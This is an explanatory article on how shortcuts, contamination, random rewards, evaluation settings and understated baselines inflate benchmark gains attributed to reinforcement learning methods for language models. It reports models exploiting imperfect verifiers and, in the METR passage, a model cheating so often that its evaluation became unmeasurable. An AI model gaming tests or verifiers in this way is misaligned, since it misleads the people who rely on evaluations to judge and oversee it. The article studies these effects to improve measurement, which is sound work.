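# When benchmark gains come from shortcuts: how exploitation misleads comparisons of AI training methods

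## How a benchmark score comes to stand for a training method

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. The tasks might be competition mathematics problems, bugs in real software or science questions, and the score is usually the share of tasks that earned credit. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use benchmarks to track what their models can do, and researchers also use them to decide which training method works better. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were capabilities, so they treat a model that scores high on mathematics problems as one that can reason mathematically.

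A model can score well on a benchmark by using shortcuts, which are ways of getting credit on a task without the ability that the task's designers wanted to test. For example, it might recall a published answer or pick up on a telltale word in the question. Exploitation is a model's use of shortcuts, whether or not anyone intended it. A training method that makes exploitation more common raises the model's score, and can therefore beat a rival method that taught the model more. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found this problem in mathematics, logic puzzles, software engineering and science questions.

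### The usual argument for a method

To test a new training method, researchers typically use it to train an existing model, then compare the trained model's benchmark score with that of a baseline, either the original model or one trained another way. They credit the difference in scores to the method.

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao and colleagues used benchmark gains as evidence for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. After a round of this training, their model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). They described the improvement as "showcasing the effectiveness of reinforcement learning". The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI reported a much larger jump in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training a model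 called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone raised its average accuracy on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company also credited reinforcement learning for this gain.

The reward for R1-Zero came mostly from a verifier, a program or rule that decides whether an output counts as correct. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI added an equally weighted reward for enclosing the reasoning in the right tags. Lambert and colleagues had named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). RLVR replaces the reward model of earlier methods, a separate network that learns to score outputs,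 with a verification function.

DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, a model in large-scale training finds ways to score well with them without doing the task well. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but a rule that compares final answers doesn't check how the model reached them, and a rule that runs test cases checks only the cases someone wrote. Either can produce a false positive, a wrong or invalid output that the rule accepts and rewards as much as a genuine solution.

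What the model then learns depends on the training algorithm, most commonly GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, at that point still with a learned reward model, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto algorithm for RLVR. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same question, 16 of them in the case of R1-Zero. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. For example, if 4 of 16 answers are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answers get a value of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

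This arithmetic has an awkward consequence for shortcuts. Take a question that is too hard for the model, and let one answer in 16 slip past the verifier. That answer gets a value of almost 4, more than twice what a correct answer received in the example above. So a lucky shortcut on a hard question can get a stronger push than honest work on an easier one. (GRPO also produces non-zero values when the rewards are random, which matters for some of the mathematics results.)

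Even without shortcuts, a rise in the score doesn't show which part of the training caused it, and the label "reinforcement learning" covers all the parts. Researchers investigate this with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component, keep the rest fixed, and measure again. DeepSeek-AI did this for a reward that discouraged its later model, DeepSeek-R1, from mixing languages, and found that the reward slightly lowered performance. For R1-Zero, the company also reports that it doubled the maximum length of the model's answers late in training and that accuracy jumped at that step, so some of the 62-point rise coincided with longer answers.

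### From method to score

Researchers hope that a training method raises a benchmark score by making the model better at the tasks. A capability gain is an improvement that remains when the shortcuts are removed.

A training method can also raise a benchmark score through shortcuts. One source of shortcuts is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested for it by showing models only the first 80% of each problem's text and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model used in many RLVR experiments, still reached the right answer on 58.0% of MATH-500, an older benchmark, but on 0.0% of the newer AIME 2025. A small Llama model scored 2.8% and 0.0%, respectively. The endings of some older problems may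 be easier to guess, but the Llama result makes that unlikely to explain the whole gap. If further training makes a model better at retrieving answers it has already seen, its MATH-500 score can rise without any improvement in its mathematical ability.

Finally, two training methods can score differently because their models were tested under different conditions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such conditions on mathematics benchmarks in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, moved accuracy by up to 15%, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved it by up to 8%. Prompt format and the limit on answer length also mattered. On a benchmark of 30 problems, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, so scores also vary between random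 seeds, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across the benchmarks they tested. Seed noise does not systematically favour either method unless researchers report a lucky run.

Open-RS3, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, shows how much a reported gain can shrink under equal settings. Its developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. In a standardised evaluation, Tu and colleagues got 30.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. Against that baseline, the published score would look like an 18-point gain, but under equal settings the gain is one point, well within the noise. Most of the other methods that Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested on the same starting model also showed no significant gain. DeepScaleR was the exception, rising from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. Tu and colleagues likewise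 think that RLVR works, but that researchers have overstated how well.

Settings can matter just as much for the strongest current models. One such setting is the harness, the software that runs a model on a benchmark, including its tools, files and network access. ARC Prize, which organises the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the other preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the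 gap is still large, but it falls from 92 points to 55, so a good part of the reported gap came from the change of harness rather than from a better model. OpenAI had described this effect earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using GPT-5.6 Sol as the example.

Strictly speaking, only unequal settings are a confound. A confound differs between the arms and affects the score but is not produced by the method, such as the temperature at which someone happened to run the baseline. Exploitation is an effect of the method, because training changed the model in a way that raised the score through something other than the ability being tested. From here on, "confounded" will cover both cases, since in both the score difference is a poor guide to the method's merit. Researchers can remove a confound by giving both arms the same settings. Equal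 settings do not remove exploitation, and a larger, cleaner experiment will only measure its effect more precisely. To get rid of it, researchers have to change the test or examine how the model got its score.

Interpreting a benchmark gain requires asking both whether the score measures the intended ability and whether the training method caused the gain. People can easily answer one question and think they have answered both. Psychologists call the first question construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. A careful experiment with matched settings and many seeds can establish that the method caused the gain even when the gain comes entirely from shortcuts. A benchmark without shortcuts can still mislead if a length limit cut off the baseline's answers.

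### A simple model of the score

A little algebra shows how exploitation can reverse a ranking. Let C be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, and let E be the chance that it gets credit on a task it does not solve. The solved tasks all earn credit. The rest, a share of 1 − C, earn credit at rate E. The score is then

S = C + (1 − C)E

In a hypothetical comparison, method X produces a model with C = 0.40 and E = 0.10, which scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46. Method Y produces a model with C = 0.38 and E = 0.40, which scores 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.40 = 0.628. Y scores almost 17 points higher even though it taught the model slightly less.

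A small difference in E between the methods can flip the order. Y draws level with X once its E reaches about 0.13, only three points above X's. If both models had E = 0.40, X would score 0.64 and Y 0.628, which is the right order, though the true gap of 2 points would have shrunk to 1.2. Shortcuts that are equally available to both methods, and equally used, narrow the gap without reversing it. The concern is methods that change how often the model uses shortcuts, and reinforcement learning against an imperfect verifier is an obvious candidate.

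Exploits can inflate scores more on hard benchmarks than on easy ones, because models leave more of the tasks unsolved. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks legitimately. If the share of the remaining tasks it passes through exploits rises from 10% to 40%, its score rises from 91% to 94%. If it solves only 5% legitimately, the same change raises its score from 14.5% to 43%, which would look like a breakthrough.

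E can also rise without any trick, because a model that guesses has some chance of credit on a question where "I don't know" would earn none. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 unanswered, while a version with reinforcement-learned reasoning left 103. On the questions both attempted, the reasoning version got 10.0% right, compared with 12.5% for the ordinary model. Its extra guesses would still earn some points on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

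The formula treats E as one number, although some tasks surely offer easier shortcuts than others. It also ignores correct answers that a verifier wrongly rejects, and it has no term for settings or noise. The most serious omission is that a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Such a task counts toward C and earns credit either way, so the score is unaffected. But an evaluator who catches the shortcut and marks it as a failure will underestimate C. If method Y's model used shortcuts on half of the tasks it could solve, this marking would put C at 0.19 instead of the true 0.38.

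METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, which was more frequent than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent harness. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting those runs differently gave an upper estimate of more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder, which adds that METR considers none of these values reliable. The true horizon presumably lies between them, but nobody can say where without knowing how the model would have performed without the shortcuts.

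### A case from 2019

The problem is older than reinforcement learning on language models. One well-documented case involves BERT, a language model from 2018, and a test of whether machines can follow an argument. Each item gave a claim, a reason for it, and two assumptions, and the model had to pick the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption was that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the incorrect one was that they all do.

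Habernal and colleagues concluded in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) that looking at words and phrases would not be enough to solve their test. BERT nevertheless reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, with a median of 71.2%. People without special training averaged 79.8%, and guessing would give 50%.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted BERT's high score because the model had no obvious source for the knowledge that the items required. They looked for cue words and found that "not" was the strongest. It appeared in just one of the two candidate assumptions in 64% of items, and choosing that candidate was right in 61% of those items. They then trained BERT on the candidate assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason. Its best run still scored 71%, even though it had no argument to follow.

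Their decisive step was to balance the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, when the claim became that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption became that all other search engines redirect to it. Each candidate was now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone no longer indicated whether it was correct. BERT's best run fell from 77% to 53%, and its median to 50%. In the formula, C had been close to zero all along, and the earlier result had come from E.

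This result is stronger evidence than the run without the arguments. That run shows that cues could produce most of the score, but not that BERT relied on them when it had the whole item. Balancing did not remove every shortcut. When Niven and Kao also trained on negated items, accuracy rose above chance again, which they attributed to other regularities in the wording. Habernal and colleagues had already tried something close to balancing. They added the reversed items to their training data, saw their models drop to chance, and took this as a sign that the task required real comprehension.

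The original scores also gave a misleading comparison of methods. BERT's best run beat the best runs of two simpler models by more than 17 points on the original test, which would normally be good evidence for BERT's way of learning language. On the balanced test, all three models performed at chance. BERT was the stronger learner, and Niven and Kao found signs that it had learned when to ignore "not" and use subtler cues instead.

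## Random rewards that raised maths scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards of 1 or 0 assigned by coip flip, regardless of whether its answers were correct. (The lead author is not the Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) The model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the same training used true rewards. The result resembles Niven and Kao's finding that BERT still scored 71% on a test of argument after they removed the argument.

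The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by then the default choice for open research on RLVR. Someone who tested a new reward on this model and saw a 20-point gain would probably have concluded that the reward worked, even though random rewards produced about the same gain.

### The experiment

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on the problems collected for DeepScaleR, with 16 answers per problem. They changed only the rule for assigning rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

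| Reward | An answer earns 1 if it... | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | has the correct final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | wins a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding incorrect answers can raise scores because many wrong labels are close to the right answer, and a model can match one only by doing some sensible working and stating a readable result. Neither explanation applies to random rewards, which don't depend on the model's answer, so the later dispute has centred on them.

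Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 also raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, after a period in which it fluctuated. At 0.001, only about 1 in 63 groups of 16 answers contains any reward. With 64 problems per step, the model learns from roughly one problem per step. At a probability of zero, nothing changed, as the arithmetic of GRPO requires.

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on nine more models, including general-purpose Qwen models, several versions of Meta's Llama 3, and OLMo2, whose training data is public. The misleading rewards often helped the Qwen models but almost never helped the others. OLMo2-7B improved only with true rewards, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct only with rewards that carried some information about the answer.

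The gains also shrank on new questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and true rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all of the models, true rewards had a clear lead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a small real effect could go undetected.

The most direct evidence that such gains can mislead comparisons came from two published methods that use very little supervision. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, and one-shot RL trains it on a single problem. When Shao and colleagues re-ran them, both matched training with true rewards on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve other models. Testing only on Qwen would have made them look as effective as ordinary RLVR.

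### Why coin flips should teach nothing

Written as a formula, the value that GRPO gives to answer i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and a coin flip decides whether each one is rewarded, which gives 16 equally likely outcomes. The table groups these outcomes by how many answers are rewarded. The last column adds up the values that any one answer receives across the outcomes in that row.

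| Winners | Outcomes | Value of a winner | Value of a loser | Total for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | −1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3 × 0.58 − 1.73 = 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

Every row comes to zero, so the average push on an answer is zero whether it is right or wrong. This holds even though Qwen already solves many problems. Most of the answers the coin rewards are correct, but Shao and colleagues point out that most of the answers it punishes are correct too.

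Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, give the general rule. If the errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they scale the training signal by

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

A fair coin accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A biased coin also gives zero, because it raises one error rate by as much as it lowers the other. According to one analysis in the survey, a model trained with J = 0 should drift without direction. In another surveyed study, researchers inverted the reward on half of the questions, which also makes J zero, and the model learned nothing.

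Individual updates are still not zero, because in most groups some answers are rewarded and others are not. The model therefore changes, but this does not explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores should rise.

### How clipping could supply a direction

Shao and colleagues looked for the direction in the training algorithm itself, in a safety limit called clipping. It works as follows.

1. The model writes a batch of answers and then takes several update steps on that batch, eight in these experiments.
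2. For each token (a word or piece of a word), GRPO tracks the ratio R between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the batch.
3. If the answer has a positive value, GRPO stops pushing its tokens up once R passes 1.2. If the answer has a negative value, GRPO stops pushing them down once R falls below 0.8.
4. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel while R lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones.

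If μ is the average strength of the upward pushes, the expected gradient is +μ∇R below the band, zero inside it and −μ∇R above it. By itself, this gradient treats all tokens alike, since it pulls each one back towards where it started.

The asymmetry arises because a probability cannot exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 before the downward pull began, which is impossible. A token with a probability of 0.02 meets that pull at 0.024. Clipping does not itself raise the probability of likely tokens, but it lets their random increases last while limiting those of unlikely tokens. Over many batches, the argument goes, the model concentrates on what it already tended to write.

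To test this, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways: by deleting it from the code, and in two other set-ups by changing the batch sizes so that the model took only one update per batch, which keeps R at 1. Random rewards added about 21 points with clipping but produced no meaningful gain without it, on average across several seeds. The runs with the clipping code deleted were erratic, and some still reached high accuracy. The runs with altered batch sizes were steadier, but they took an eighth as many updates, so they might have had less opportunity to drift.

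Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, copied the training settings and got nearly the opposite result: their unclipped runs often improved, while their clipped runs sometimes declined. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They used a bound on its influence to calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping.

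That comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than it seems. Under random rewards, the ordinary updates are large but point in no consistent direction, so they mostly cancel out, while a small steady push accumulates. A push one-seventeenth the size of the ordinary updates would match their combined effect after about 17² ≈ 290 updates, and a 300-step run contains 2,400. It could take longer, since seventeen is a lower bound on the ratio and the real push may not be steady. The conflicting training runs are the stronger objection. Both teams saw large differences between seeds, and neither ran enough seeds to show that the other's result was likely due to chance.

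Chen and colleagues do find that clipping made the model's outputs more uniform, while training without it made them more varied. Accuracy could rise in both cases, so they conclude that uniformity does not explain the gains either. The June 2025 abstract of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism to future work. Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision, two months after Chen and colleagues raised their objection.

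### Reasoning in code

Strengthening a model's existing habits raises its score only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they call code reasoning. In 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, the model wrote Python code and then predicted its output, with no means of running it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%.

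Using code more often can account for a good part of the gain. If the model had only made that change, and had stayed as accurate as before with and without code, its score would have risen from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That rise is roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. The estimate assumes that the problems on which the model switched to code were no harder than those for which it already used code. Averaging over the different rewards, Shao and colleagues attribute 58.3% of the improvement to problems where the model changed from words to code.

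They also changed the model's behaviour directly, which is better evidence than the correlation. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding every answer that contained the word "python" also raised scores, but again only for the Qwen2.5-Math models. On a different set of arithmetic tasks, described by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound verifier. Reinforcing a habit evidently helps only where the habit goes with correct answers.

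Code reasoning explains only part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to answers without Python, its benefit disappeared, but the incorrect reward, restricted in the same way, still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They found that avoiding repetition also helped, and there may be other useful habits. The model was also sensitive to its prompt. Before any training, a paragraph of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text raised its score from 49.4% to 68.8%, although other irrelevant prompts did not always help. A low starting score may therefore explain some of the gain, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list the paper among results with disputed baselines.

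### Remembered problems

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500 with its solutions, random rewards might raise its score just by helping it recall them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the random-reward gain and then tested the model's memory more strictly than Tu and colleagues had. They showed it the first 60% of each problem and checked whether it could write the rest of the problem word for word.

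| Benchmark, first 60% of each problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 3.80% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 0.00% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Skill at mathematics doesn't let anyone reconstruct the exact wording of a question, so Qwen's ability to do so is hard to explain without contamination. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, and 41.2% when it saw only the first 40% of the text. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2.0% correctly.

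Although Qwen remembers the test, random rewards could still have raised its scores in some other way, so Wu and colleagues needed problems it could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, and called the result RandomCalculation. They trained Qwen separately on 5-step and 10-step expressions, each time using 700 problems and holding back 300. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which faded on the longer problems. When the team inverted the rewards, performance collapsed.

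Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause, and that the result rules out the rival idea that Qwen is simply good enough at mathematics to benefit from noisy training. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second goes too far. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than freshness. It asks for long decimals, which a model can hardly get right by imagining the output of a program, so code reasoning may be much less useful there. Its reward also gives partial credit:

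r = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

An answer that is 1% off on a large number still earns a reward of about 0.495. The RandomCalculation curves track this reward, whereas the MATH-500 curves track the share of exactly correct answers. A set of new competition problems, marked right or wrong, would have isolated contamination better. AIME 2025 comes close to that, and the random-reward gain largely disappeared on it, but it has few problems and is harder than MATH-500.

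Two further findings are consistent with memorisation but do not prove it. On MATH-500, the model's answers before and after training shared more wording under random rewards than under correct ones (overlap scores of 0.601 and 0.555). Wu and colleagues interpret this as retrieval of memorised answers, but training that changes the model less would also increase the overlap. They also found that most of the apparent gain only brought Qwen up to what it already scored without its chat template, the fixed wrapper around a user's question. A model that reasons better in a familiar format would show the same pattern. However, Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in common benchmark problems changed, which memory of the final answers cannot explain.

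The memorisation and clipping explanations are compatible. Wu and colleagues apply the clipping argument to memorised solutions. A token from a memorised answer may have a probability of 0.85, which can keep rising, while a typical token in a 10-step calculation has a probability of about 0.5, which clipping caps at 0.6.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes a switch from reasoning to memorised answers to particular layers in the network, which it names the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapter. Its choice of test questions weakens this conclusion, because it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. A problem that the model began to solve by writing Python would also meet that condition, so the layers might be involved in improvement generally rather than in recall.

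### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on how good the model already is at the task. Their best evidence is a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary Llama models get worse with random rewards, but this one rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before the run became unstable and its accuracy crashed. It showed comparable gains with clipping, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and possibly contaminated, did not. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on past AIME problems instead of the easier DeepScaleR set, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

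So the effect is not unique to Qwen, and contamination is not enough to produce it. It is unclear whether contamination is necessary, because Chen and colleagues note that both the Llama model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. Their result for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is also in tension with that of Shao and colleagues, who did see slow gains from random rewards in that model.

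The mathematical part of the argument explains less than it seems to. Suppose n of G answers are correct. With true rewards, the correct answers would receive a total advantage of n(1 − n/G) before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For 12 correct answers out of 16, that is 12 × 0.25 = 3. Chen and colleagues define the "damage" from random rewards as the part of this total that goes missing, and prove that it averages n(G − n)/G. The two formulas are equal, so the average damage is the whole total, which is 3 in this example.

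The two expressions are identical, so on average random rewards remove the whole signal for every model. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. A weak model with 4 correct answers out of 16 also loses 3. Chen and colleagues show that when most answers are correct, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong ones, and that the damage varies less as a model approaches full marks. The smaller variation would explain why strong models have smoother accuracy curves, but none of these findings explains why the curves rise.

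*Mirage or Method?* (2025) makes a similar case about the match between model and task, which it measures by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that rewards need not be accurate, held only where the starting model already had a high pass@k. Ordinary training with correct rewards worked more widely. Pass@k therefore helps predict when an inaccurate reward will appear to work, but it doesn't separate skill from memory, since a model that has memorised a benchmark will also have a high pass@k on it.

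### Identical answers, different learners

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the answers' quality from that of the state of the model learning from them. The researchers used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of pre-training, the long first phase on mostly web text. The later one had also been through mid-training, on 5 billion more tokens of selected, more task-focused material. Each version wrote a set of answers to synthetic maths problems. The researchers then trained both versions on each set, using the same coin-flip rewards, and ran every combination 16 times.

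| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many wrong answers happen to get a reward. That number was the same for both learners here, so the account cannot explain the difference.

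The 80% figure comes from a single run. Its climb from 13.5% adds more than 4 points to the average over 16 runs, so the other 15 runs in that row must have gained less than half a point on average. The last row is more convincing because its average stays near 12 points without the best run. Picking the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, which the reward was supposed to exclude. The averages are therefore safer for comparing training methods.

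In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither condition gave the model a problem to solve, so it could not have been earning rewards for good solutions. The instruction apparently prompts a way of working that random rewards can then reinforce by chance.

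Mao and colleagues propose using random-reward training to test what a model could soon learn to do, which its current score may not reflect. Two saved versions of OLMo that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The researchers describe three stages across training: early versions barely improve with any reward, later ones improve with correct rewards, and after the start of mid-training some also improve with random rewards. A similar order appeared when they fine-tuned the models on worked examples with the numbers masked. This fine-tuning involves no clipping, so clipping is unlikely to explain the stages.

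The problems were synthetic, so the models could not have memorised them, which counts against contamination as a complete explanation. The models may still have trained on similar problems. The large gains appeared just after OLMo began to train on task-focused data, as expected if random rewards bring out recently learned routines.

### Where the dispute stands

Four teams have produced large gains from random rewards, in more than one model family, but the effect is fragile. Oertell and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found no consistent improvement and sometimes a decline. They attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500. The starting model also clearly determines much of the result, so a gain on one model family is poor evidence for a training method.

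Nobody has established how much of the 21.4 points came from memory and how much from better use of existing skills. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the gain on problems that the model can complete from a fragment with the gain on problems that it cannot. The role of clipping is also unresolved, and settling it would require many more seeds under identical settings.

Researchers also disagree over what to call the gain. The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML conference describes improvements that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", while Mao and colleagues describe a dormant capability that training makes usable. The right description depends largely on the shortcut. Recalling a published solution is exploitation, and the gain from it should vanish on new problems. Working through a problem in Python is arguably a legitimate skill that the original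 prompt failed to bring out, and the gain from it could carry over to new problems of the same kind.

Whether the model drew on memory or skill matters less for judging a reward, because random rewards supplied neither. True rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did, and only that 7.7-point margin is evidence that correctness feedback helped. Even the margin is approximate, because the two kinds of training changed the model differently. Under true rewards, the model's use of code rose at first, then fell as its answers in plain words became more accurate, which suggests that it was learning something random rewards could not teach. Without the random-reward run, the whole 29.1-point gain would have been credited to correctness feedback. *Spurious Rewards* now recommends such a run as a control.

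## Seven reinforcement learning papers and their understated baselines

In the random-reward experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same untrained model, it solved 64.3%. The 15-point gap is about half the gain that Shao and colleagues reported for training with true rewards.

In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers for understated baselines. They compared each paper's reported score for its model before reinforcement learning with the developer's official figure or the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers the reported baseline was well below the other figure, and in "quite a few cases" the model scored lower after training than the properly measured baseline. They argue that the papers leave the training's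 contribution unclear, but do not claim that it had no effect.

Most of the seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported large gains from very little supervision. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a single problem. Three papers trained a model to be more confident in its own answers: *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* rewarded agreement among a model's answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* raised the probability of a reference answer instead of checking the model's own.

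### The gain left after correction

The table shows the correction for two of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* and the one-problem paper by Wang and colleagues. The standardised baselines come from Hochlehnert and colleagues, and all figures are percentages or percentage points on MATH-500.

| Training | Reported baseline | After training | Reported gain | Standardised baseline | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
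| Format reward, 7B model | 49.4 | 63.2 | 13.8 | 64.3 | −1.1 |
| Random reward, 7B model | 49.4 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 64.3 | 6.5 |
| Incorrect reward, 7B model | 49.4 | 73.5 | 24.1 | 64.3 | 9.2 |
| Majority vote, 7B model | 49.4 | 76.5 | 27.1 | 64.3 | 12.2 |
| True reward, 7B model | 49.4 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 64.3 | 14.2 |
| One training problem, 1.5B model | 36.0 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 51.7 | 21.9 |

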